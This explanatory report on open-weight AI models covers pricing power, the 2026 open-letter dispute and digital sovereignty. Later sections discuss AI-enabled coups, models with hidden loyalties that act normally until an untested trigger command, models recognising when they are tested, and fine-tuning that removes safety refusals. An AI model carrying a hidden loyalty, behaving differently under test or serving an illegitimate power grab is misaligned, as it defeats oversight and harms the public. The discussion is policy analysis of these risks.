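# Open models, the decentralization of power and digital sovereignty

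## What open weights are, and what kinds of power are at stake

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, stays on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls. Customers use it through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Governments, companies and researchers have argued, especially since 2023, over whether developers should keep releasing strong models openly. Supporters say open release guards against monopoly and dependence on foreign suppliers, while opponents say it hands out dangerous tools that nobody can take back.

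### How developers make and remake models

A language model is a very large network of simple calculations. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each calculation feeds into the next. These numbers start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs text through the network, has it predict the next token (a piece of text, often part of a word), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model's abilities are stored in its weights, and the developer can use the model without the training text. *The Rise of Open Weights*, from the software consultancy Scott Logic, explains that running a model takes only the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the network fits together.

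Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and a single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training costs. Scott Logic gives outside estimates of about $170 million for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and about $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Llama 3.1 is open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model for free and pay only for the computing needed to run it.

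The weights are a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Graham and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope* gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes, or between four and five bits per parameter. The file would fit on an external hard drive from an ordinary shop, but no ordinary computer could run the model at a useful speed.

Many developers never train a model from scratch and instead modify an existing one, called the base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. Continued pretraining uses large amounts of new text, often in a language that the base model handles badly. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Vicuna, an early example, combined fine-tuning and distillation. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA weights on about 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT.

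Distillation matters to the argument about power because developers can use it to copy abilities from a closed model without seeing its weights. Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot denies it and credits changes to the architecture. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar charge against DeepSeek in 2025 and never published their evidence. The public record doesn't settle whether the charges are right, but if they are, some of the abilities that open models spread were first developed in closed laboratories, and open developers would fall further behind without access to closed models.

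The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power on each answer. People can therefore go on improving an open-weight model after its release without its developer, but someone with few chips will get less out of the same weights than someone with many.

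### Degrees of openness

Developers keep some closed models for internal use only. They sell access to others through an API, and sometimes let customers do limited fine-tuning on the developer's servers and terms. An open-weight model's parameters are available to outsiders. Open-source AI also includes enough of the code and information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts a model as open only if its weights are available, and treats everything else as a matter of degree.

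Scott Logic measures models against the four freedoms of open-source software (to use, study, modify and share) and concludes that the vast majority of "open" models in 2026 fail because their makers don't release the training data. It argues that without the data, nobody can study a model or easily modify it. The claim about modification seems too strong, since the same account describes how Perplexity, an American search company, had only the weights of DeepSeek's R1 but fine-tuned it to remove or reduce the censorship DeepSeek had trained into it. Without the data, outsiders can't rebuild the model, and often can't explain why it gives the answer it does.

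Companies and newspapers use "open source" much more loosely than this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, titled his defence of the Llama releases "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", although Llama 2's licence required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Licences vary. Amazon lets anyone adapt its Ergo model and build commercial products on it, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Moonshot lets companies use Kimi K3 internally for free, but a business that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement. Graham and Xu call that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

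### What a download gives and what it leaves out

The developer of a closed model can change or retire it, but a hospital that has downloaded and tested an open-weight model can keep running the same version for years. The hospital can also adapt the model without asking permission. If it runs the model on-premises, meaning on machines it owns or controls, it doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. Amazon (2026), announcing Ergo, says customers told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Amazon has a product to promote, but the point about data holds as long as users run the model themselves. A company that uses an open-weight model through another company's API sends its data to that host, much as it would with a closed model.

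No one else can switch off a copy of an open model that runs on the user's own machines. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. When a closed model is withdrawn, its customers have no copy they can keep using.

The list of what doesn't come with the file is about as long:

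- The training data, in nearly all cases.
- The next version. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018, released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and kept GPT-3 closed. Whoever had GPT-2 still had GPT-2.
- Chips. The smallest version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and the full-precision version needs 16 processors, by the figures in Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.
- Support and testing. Amazon's announcement of Ergo mentions no Indian language, so Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* advises teams that work in one to test the model before they rely on it. That work falls to the user.

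### Where control can rest

An AI service can be thought of as a stack of layers, each controlled by someone. Downloading a model's weights changes who controls some of those layers but not others.

| Layer | What it consists of | What a download changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and inference | Nothing; the user still has to buy or rent them |
| Cloud | Data centres that rent out computing | The user can choose among providers, or do without one |
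| Data | The text and other material used in training | Usually nothing |
| Base model | The trained weights | The user holds a permanent copy |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning and continued pretraining | The user needs no approval from the developer |
| Hosting | Running the model as a service for others | Anyone with the hardware can do it, within the licence |
| Application | The product that people see and use | Its maker can swap the model underneath |

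Control over Kimi K3 is spread unevenly across these layers. Its weights are free, but analysts quoted in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* expect few customers to run a model of that size themselves. Most companies would use it through a cloud provider, and in August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest American providers, for up to 30 per cent of what they earned from it. So most American firms that use this Chinese model may get it through those three companies, even though anyone can download it. Graham and Xu see a further risk for Moonshot. Washington has been debating how to block or discourage Chinese open-weight models, and a revenue-sharing contract would give it something to act against that a free download does not.

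Amazon gives away Ergo's weights, but it also designs chips, rents out cloud computing, hosts the model for a fee and sells a coding tool that uses it. Giving away the weights can bring customers to these other businesses.

### Who has released strong open models

- July 2022: BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers led by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 46 human languages.
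- February 2023: Meta offered LLaMA to academic researchers, and about a week later somebody leaked the weights to everyone else.
- July 2023: Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.
- During 2023: Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates brought out open-weight models of their own.
- July 2024: Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model up to then.
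- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning benchmarks.
- July 2025: Moonshot released Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, as reported by Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*.
- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models in more than five years by the count in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*.
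- July 2026: Moonshot released the weights of K3, which it had announced eleven days earlier on its Kimi blog with the admission that it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.
- December 2026: Amazon released Ergo, the first open-weight model that it had built in-house.

Companies often released these models for commercial reasons. Meta earned its money from advertising and had no plan to sell models. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Graham and Xu report that it did so badly that the company opened later ones to get noticed. Companies can stop releasing open models when their reasons change, so the supply of future open models is much less certain than the continued availability of existing ones.

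### Four kinds of power

People who say that open weights "decentralize power" may mean different kinds of power. One is the market power of firms, which is the ability to set prices and terms because customers have no alternative. Another is the political power of states, which is a government's ability to compel others, for example by banning chip exports. A third is power within a state, meaning who rules and whether courts, voters and legislatures can check them. The extreme case is a power grab, in which a small group uses AI to seize illegitimate political control. A fourth is digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or community to decide how its digital systems work and to keep them running without another's permission. Governments that pursue it often speak of "sovereign AI", meaning models, chips or data centres that the state controls or has built for its own use.

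Suppose that a European country's tax authority replaces a closed American model with Kimi K3, running on its own servers. The American supplier loses a customer and a little market power, while Nvidia may gain some if the authority buys its chips. The US government can no longer cut off the authority's access to its model but can still restrict the chips. The Chinese government may gain some influence if the authority comes to depend on future Kimi models. The country is more sovereign, at least for as long as the hardware lasts. Its taxpayers are no better protected against their own government, which now has a tool that no outside company can monitor or withdraw.

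So a release can reduce the concentration of power in one of these senses and increase it in another. Writers blur these senses further by using "democratization" for wider access, shared profits and shared control.

### Proliferation, and why nobody can undo a release

Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who could not otherwise have had it. Releasing a model that only drafts emails is not proliferation, however many people download it. Neither is releasing a model that could help with a cyberattack if the attackers could already get equal help elsewhere. A claim that a release caused proliferation therefore needs evidence of both what the model lets a malicious user do and what that user could have done without it.

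A release is permanent because every copy of the file works as well as the original and runs without contacting its maker. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence for future versions, but neither step affects copies already on other people's disks. CSET concludes that an opened model "cannot later be closed or effectively contained". Meta intended LLaMA for academics, but after it leaked in 2023, hobbyists were soon running it on a MacBook and a Raspberry Pi.

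When the developer of a closed model discovers misuse, it can cut off the account or change the model. The developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Licences deter companies that have something to lose in court, but not most criminals. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in refusals. Perplexity used it to strip Chinese censorship from R1, and someone else could use it to remove a refusal to help with fraud.

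Not every release has serious consequences. Most people lack the chips to run the largest models, and newer models soon surpass older ones. But others can improve a model after its release, so a developer deciding whether to publish has to judge what it might be able to do in a year or two, as well as what it can do at release.

### The two claims, and the evidence on them

Defenders of open release claim that it disperses power. Researchers, small firms and governments can build on strong models without permission from a few rich companies, and no single owner can decide who uses them. Critics claim that it mainly disperses danger, because hostile states and criminals receive the same weights while chips, cloud services and money stay as concentrated as before. CSET traces both the benefits and the risks to the fact that anyone can access, inspect and alter the weights. Both claims could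 therefore be true, and the dispute is over how much power and danger open release disperses, to whom, and at which layer of the AI stack.

CSET also observes that many of the effects are hard to quantify, so people fall back on what they already care about most. It wrote in the months after a US executive order of October 2023 and considered only the models of that time. Its definitions have held up, but its assessment of benefits and risks concerns models much weaker than K3 or Ergo.

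There are several kinds of evidence since then. Theory comes first because it can predict the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it occurs, though rarely its size. Measurements and forecasts of capability come next, and they bear on how far open models trail closed ones. Figures on downloads, usage and revenue show who adopts open models and who profits from them, while running costs show who can afford to run them. Experiments then test whether communities can really change a model's language and values. Case reports come last, and they cover governments in Europe and the Global South, the access restrictions of 2026, and authoritarian states and their dissidents. These reports bear most directly on the question of power, but they are also the hardest to generalize from.

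## The argument that open weights spread economic power, and its critics

People who say that open weights spread economic power often say that they "democratize" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at how AI companies talk about democratization and found four meanings:

- Democratizing use makes AI tools available to more people.
- Democratizing development lets more people help to design and build AI.
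- Democratizing profits spreads the money that AI companies make, for instance through taxes or donations.
- Democratizing governance gives more people a say in how AI is used, built and shared.

Releasing a model's weights helps most with development, because other people can then modify the model. Seger and colleagues list other things those people need, such as computing power, training and someone to coordinate the work. A release also helps people use AI, though a person without suitable hardware may get more from a closed chatbot with a free tier.

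Under the Windfall Clause, one proposal for sharing AI profits, a firm would commit to donating part of its profits if they ever exceeded, say, 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Releasing a model's weights does not redistribute profits in this way. At most, it reduces them because customers pay less.

Of the four meanings of democratization, an open release does least for governance. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended his company's open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the technology. But Stability AI made that decision alone. Seger and colleagues think governance takes precedence over the other three meanings, because wider access is only democratic if the people it affects would choose it. They suggest the term "broad accessibility" when people only mean that everyone can have the technology.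 Ovadya kept to this view in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), which argues that democratizing AI takes democratic governance and proposes a scale for measuring it.

This seems right about the word, but it leaves a practical problem, which Seger and colleagues partly concede. Existing democratic institutions work only within democratic countries. A hospital in Nairobi has no say in decisions made in Washington or Beijing, and a copy of the weights may give it more control than any consultation an American company is likely to run.

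### How an open model limits what a closed one can charge

The main economic argument is about prices. Suppose that a firm gets v_c dollars' worth of work a month from a closed model and pays p_c for it. An open model would give the firm v_o dollars' worth of work and cost c_o to run. The firm gains v_c − p_c from the closed model and would gain v_o − c_o from the open one, so it stays with the closed model only while

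v_c − p_c ≥ v_o − c_o, or, rearranged, p_c ≤ c_o + (v_c − v_o).

So the closed developer can charge at most what the open model costs to run, plus the difference in what the two models are worth to the buyer. The table shows this maximum price for a closed model worth $100 a month and an open model that costs $15 a month to run. All the figures are invented.

| Worth of the open model (v_o) | Highest price for the closed model | What the firm gains at that price |
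|---|---|---|
| $90 | $25 | $75 |
| $60 | $55 | $45 |
| $30 | $85 | $15 |
| $15 | $100 | $0 |

When the open model is nearly as good, the closed developer can charge only a quarter of what its model is worth. Each extra dollar of difference between the models raises the most it can charge by a dollar. In the last row, the open model costs as much to run as it is worth, so the developer can charge the full $100, as if no open model existed. If the open model were any worse, the formula would give a price above $100, but the firm would do without AI rather than pay it.

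The last column always equals v_o − c_o, until that difference reaches zero. The open model guarantees the buyer a minimum gain, but it doesn't give the buyer a share of new progress in closed models. If the closed model's value rises to $300 while the open model's stays at $90, the ceiling rises to $225. The buyer still gains $75, and the closed developer can take all the added value.

Open models could hold prices down even if few people used them, because a firm needs only a believable threat to switch. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, says that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the industry would welcome it. He buys models, so he would know, but he was describing what he expects, not an effect he had measured.

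There are some complications:

- **Switching costs.** Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* makes the point that changing models can look trivial until a company finds out how much of its product depends on one model's habits and failures. If the move costs our firm the equivalent of $20 a month, the ceiling in the first row rises from $25 to $45.
- **Other closed models.** If a rival sells a closed model worth $98 for $20, the first developer can't charge more than $22 anyway. The open model then adds nothing, unless the rivals merge, raise prices or lose permission to sell. It works more like insurance.
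- **Different tasks.** The gap may be close to zero for summarizing emails and very large for finding a subtle bug. One open model can therefore set a low ceiling in one market and none in another.
- **The running cost.** Somebody sets the price of chips and cloud computing. If they raise c_o from $15 to $35, the ceiling also goes up by $20, and the firm loses $20 a month whichever model it uses.

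The critics have most to say about the running cost.

### What stays private after a release

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI. They accept that open models allow some outside scrutiny and experimentation, but say that a company also needs data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power to build and sell AI. A few companies hold most of the computing power, and developers rarely share their data. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the frameworks that most developers have used to build models, are free and open source, but they came from Meta and Google, and what outsiders build with them fits easily into those companies' own systems.

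That is true of who owns the layers, but buyers can still pay less. Even after the chip sellers have raised the running cost to $35, our invented firm pays at most $45 for a model that would otherwise cost it up to $100. The paper also came out before DeepSeek's R1, when the best-known open models came largely from the American companies it criticizes. That made it easier to see openness as another of their tools. Chinese laboratories have weakened that part of the argument, though they also need chips.

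A company may even give a model away because it owns one of the other layers. Suppose a customer will pay $100 a month for an assistant, which needs both a model and the computing to run it. If the model's owner charges $60, a cloud company can charge no more than $40. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100, although competition from other clouds may keep the price well below that. Economists call such products complements, and a seller of one gains when the other gets cheaper. Amazon's release of Ergo fits this pattern, since Amazon rents out computing. The customer may still be better off, but much of the money the model's owner loses can go to the cloud company.

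Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, examines the same question through value chains, the series of firms that each add something to a product before it reaches its user. He treats openness as a relation between firms, in which the company that trains the model in effect outsources work to the firms that adapt and apply it. Those firms pay no fee but can still become dependent on that company. A business that has built its tools and its staff's skills around Llama has no contract with Meta and no say in whether Meta releases another version or what that version is like.

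Foster is less pessimistic than Widder and colleagues. He thinks even partly open models let firms outside the leading group cut costs, build skills and learn the technology. He also expects the leading firms to keep releasing models because they are competing for global leadership, a motive he calls "strategic market openness". But the history he recounts gives enthusiasts reason for caution. Twenty years ago, some scholars expected open-source software to bring about a new kind of economy based on volunteers and commons. Instead, the big cloud and platform companies built very profitable services on top of that software.

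The blogger pgasawa argues in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that too few organizations will train truly open models at the frontier because the returns are so uncertain. Open models limit what closed developers can charge only while their value keeps up with that of closed models, so someone has to keep paying to train new ones.

### Who defines "open"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, began work on a definition for AI in 2022 and published the first version in October 2024. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it as largely an adaptation of the software definition, with the same four freedoms. Companies are not required to follow it. *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 preprint by Widder and colleagues, had complained that "open" was often closer to marketing than to a technical description.

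Money can depend on how "open" is defined. If lawmakers regulate "open" models more lightly, whoever defines the word decides which companies benefit. The word also carries a good reputation from software, where anyone could read the code and rebuild the program, although nobody can read trillions of parameters in that way. The *Nature* paper objects to this borrowing of software's reputation. Less than two years later, the industry's most prominent defence of open weights began with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s.

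### The letter of July 2026

That defence was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) reported that the first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, still not including Anthropic.

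The signatories say that open weights create competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers costs and keeps the gains from ending up "in a few hands". They also say that an organization can keep expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and run cheaper ones for everything else. They make the familiar points about controlling data and adapting models, and add that customers avoid being locked into one provider.

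The price argument supports the claim about competition among developers, at least where the gap is small, but it gives no reason to expect more competition in chips. More people running models means more demand for Nvidia's processors, and demand alone is far from enough to create a rival to Nvidia. The signatories seem to accept some of this, since they ask the government to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools. These requests fit Widder and colleagues' argument, though they would also bring the chip companies more customers.

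Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He concedes most of the economic case. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also admits that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this was never his goal. He disagrees with the letter mostly about safety and about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more.

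But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop "industrial-scale" distillation. By his own account, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Stopping it would therefore widen v_c − v_o and raise what Anthropic can charge, even without a ban on open models. There may be good security reasons for the policy, but buyers would still pay the higher price.

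His third proposal is mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Exempting weaker models would spare most start-ups and universities, but the tests would still cover the open models closest to the frontier, which hold prices down most. A quick test that most models pass would change little, but a slow one, or one that open models fail because nobody can monitor them after release, could raise the ceiling on prices a lot.

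### "Those with the most compute and chips"

Three weeks later, the argument shifted from bans to power. The investor Gavin Baker claimed on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had told him that Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei then wrote a long post on X, which *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) dates to 15 August.

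In the post, Amodei says that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. He attributes this to the scaling laws, the finding that models get better as developers use more computing power on them. He writes that open weights "do help some" but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he means roughly the frontier laboratories and maybe the hardware providers. The Decoder's headline, which TechFeed reproduces, was that open models "just shift power to whoever owns the chips". This is much stronger than what he wrote because it omits "do help some" and "somewhat".

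The argument depends a lot on the remark in brackets. A release returns power to the frontier laboratories if they control most of the computing, but moves it to different firms if cloud companies and chip makers do. Several competing clouds are better for a buyer than one model developer with no rivals. The kind of power also changes, because a cloud company can raise its prices but can't retrain or retire the copy of a model that a customer has on its own disk. But Amodei has a point, since most companies that use a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably rent it from one of the big clouds.

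The best-known answers mostly passed over this point. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, replied that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. As Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, he meant that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't. Amodei responds that Anthropic backs rules, such as California's SB 53 with its $500 million threshold, that exempt smaller companies. Kahn sides with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, even if the big chains find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a model.

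Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, compared AI with the printing press and the internet. In TechFeed's summary, he says that society needs AI systems with different values for the same reason that it needs different newspapers. This is a serious argument about who shapes what people read and believe, but having such a variety of systems wouldn't necessarily spread economic power. A country could have a dozen models with different values that all ran on one company's chips. In a November post quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, LeCun says that Amodei has hyped AI's dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal", and likens him to the Ottoman rulers who banned Arabic printing. NDTV notes that historians have questioned some accounts of that ban.

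The two sides are partly using different meanings from Seger's list. Sacks, Baker and LeCun want to spread the use and development of the technology itself. Amodei thinks fair institutions can also decentralize power, as courts do when they protect people who would lose out to a mob, which is much closer to governance. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, makes a complaint that Amodei's answer doesn't fully address. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes an episode in which Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users and later reversed course. He objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. The same objection could apply to a company that publishes weights, since nobody can recall them.

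### What each party sells

| Party | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Sells the chips that open and closed models run on |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computing and host other companies' models |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed late | Sell closed models; Google also rents out computing |
| Meta | Signed | Earns from advertising and releases open-weight models |
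| Replit | Signed | Buys models for its coding product |
| Databricks and Perplexity | Signed | Build products on other developers' models |
| Baker | Argued against Amodei | Invests in technology; his firm, Atreides Management, signed |
| LeCun | Argued against Amodei | Chairs AMI Labs, an AI start-up |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares |

Almost every prominent voice in this dispute has a stake in it, and Anthropic and Nvidia both had a lot to lose. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's revenue at a pace of $65 billion a year in August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described China as a potential $50 billion market, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*, and Amodei's chip controls would close that market.

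That doesn't tell us who is right. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an X user saying that a company sincerely concerned about safety would often do the same things as one entrenching its own power. Statements people make against their own interest deserve more weight, so Amodei's admission that open weights strengthen competition is stronger evidence than Nvidia's praise of them. OpenAI and Google also seem to have signed against their own interest, but their signatures are weak evidence because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model.

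Whether the formula gives a low ceiling or none depends on how far open models trail closed ones and how much an ordinary organization pays to run them. Both have to be measured, as does the number of firms that really compete to sell computing, which decides whether Amodei's remark in brackets is true. The formula also treats v_c and v_o as fixed, though low prices could change both. If open models pushed prices close to the running cost, closed developers would struggle to earn back what they spend on training. They might then train less, and any open developer who had been distilling from their models would have less to copy.

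## Open weights, seizures of power and the spread of dangerous capability

Cheaper models don't protect anyone from a government that stops obeying its own laws. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Davidson explained their argument in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

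Davidson begins with how coups work now. In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on it one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main case is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups much less well.

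Either way, the plotters need other people to cooperate. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, says that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each soldier that the others have already accepted the coup, which is why they capture radio stations. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government. Keeping power can be harder. After one coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the country returned to a more democratic government.

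AI might let plotters do without much of this cooperation. The danger could come from AI workforces loyal to one leader, from AI systems with hidden loyalties, or from exclusive access to advanced AI. Open weights would affect each of these differently.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Today, a leader who wants to break the law needs officials, police officers and soldiers to help, and some of them will refuse. AI systems that took over their jobs could simply follow instructions. Davidson's most extreme example is a robot army. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too, but he thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the president.

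Open weights would do little to reduce this danger. Citizens with a good model could write better legal complaints, but they would still have lost the power to refuse. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and having a copy of Kimi K3 doesn't make anyone's labor necessary. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that industrialization helped democracy because countries gained from having an educated, free population, and that AI may reverse this.

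An open model could make it easier for a leader to seize power, because no company can withdraw it and the government can fine-tune away its refusals. A company that keeps its model closed can refuse to help. This offers little protection, since the government can threaten the company or train its own model, but releasing the weights removes even that protection.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, is less worried about governments. On his blog, antirez, he argues that a government needs many people to agree before it can do something terrible, and that this limits what it does. That has often been true, but Davidson argues that AI could remove this limit by replacing those people. If AI can do that, history is a weak guide to what governments will do.

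### Hidden loyalties

A model could appear to serve everyone while secretly favouring whoever tampered with its training, such as a company's chief executive, a minister or a foreign intelligence agency. Davidson doesn't think the plotters would have to tamper with every system. He says it would be enough if 10 per cent were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

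Open weights help a bit here because outsiders can examine the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the parameters, which an API doesn't give. The framework is a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

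But examining a model doesn't guarantee finding a hidden loyalty in it, because the model might behave normally until it received a command that no tester had tried. Tse and colleagues also note that frontier models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. An army could also publish one model and run another. Only someone with access to the army's machines could check which model it was running, and that person could inspect a closed model just as well. Independent auditors could therefore provide much of this benefit without a public release, as long as the government gives them access.

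A release can also spread the problem. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few base models, a flaw in one of those models spreads to every product built on it, and nobody can force every user to install a fix. If half of a country's ministries built their systems on one open model with a hidden loyalty, each ministry's fine-tuning might or might not remove it, and the ministry would have no easy way to tell. If even a fifth of those systems stayed loyal, the plotters would already have Davidson's 10 per cent.

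### Exclusive access to advanced AI

Open weights are most useful against exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson says plotters gain a strategic advantage if they control powerful AI and can keep similarly powerful AI from their opponents. An executive coup is usually a long struggle in which the leader wins some court cases and elections and loses others, so better advice from AI could matter at every step.

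Suppose a president orders the country's three AI companies to close the accounts of a newspaper and the main opposition party a month before an election. If both depend on closed models, three phone calls are enough to cut them off. If they run an open model on their own machines, the police have to find and seize the machines, and judges and foreign journalists may notice. Rival politicians, courts and ordinary citizens would also keep their copies. The Microsoft letter says that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It refers to failures and security breaches, but the phrase also applies to a government order like this one.

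Davidson argues for wide access to capable AI, which isn't quite the same as arguing for open weights. A court that subscribes to the best closed model also has access to capable AI, and its model is better than an open one. But someone can cancel the subscription, most likely during a crisis in which the court needs it.

There are serious limits to this protection:

- **The plotters may have a better model.** Davidson's condition is that opponents have *similarly* powerful AI, and open models trail closed ones. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He meant China, but the point applies anywhere. No policy on releases affects a model that nobody was going to release.
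- **They may have far more chips.** A newspaper that managed to buy the 16 processors for full-precision Ergo could run one copy, while a government with 160,000 could run 10,000. One copy may be enough to find the illegal clause in a decree. It is nowhere near enough to defend thousands of computers against 10,000 copies that are looking for ways in.
- **They may move too fast.** In Singh's account of military coups, loyal soldiers lose because they don't know that most of their colleagues are loyal too. A model on a laptop can't tell them that.

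These limits suggest that open weights would hinder a slow executive coup more than a fast military one, and only if the opposition had a model nearly as capable as the government's and enough chips to run it. That would still be useful, since Davidson thinks executive coups are the greater danger to mature democracies.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A developer can't switch off a criminal's copy of its open model, for the same reason that a president can't switch off a newspaper's. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede this and add that modified versions are hard to trace. The developer also can't see what the criminal asks the model.

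The refusals that developers train into a model don't last long either. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of model versions whose makers have deliberately removed every safeguard. Hundreds of them appeared after OpenAI released gpt-oss. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training, and fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose can weaken that training by accident.

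The size of the largest models gives some protection, because few people have the chips and skill to fine-tune them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to be the main danger at the frontier. But one such group could remove the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users would then need only the hardware to run it.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to unlock. Sanfilippo thinks this would work well because a model that never learned some branch of biology can't pick it up from the limited amount of text a user can give it at once. Recent studies found that filtering the data didn't make models worse at unrelated tasks, and Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences. But they warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody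 supplies while it is running. So filtering probably does more to stop a beginner, who doesn't know what to supply, than an expert.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but said that this shouldn't count as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the models of that time, but very little about much more capable ones.

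### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

The Microsoft letter's main answer to these worries is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Open models also let many separate teams look for weaknesses and fix them. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei says wide access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

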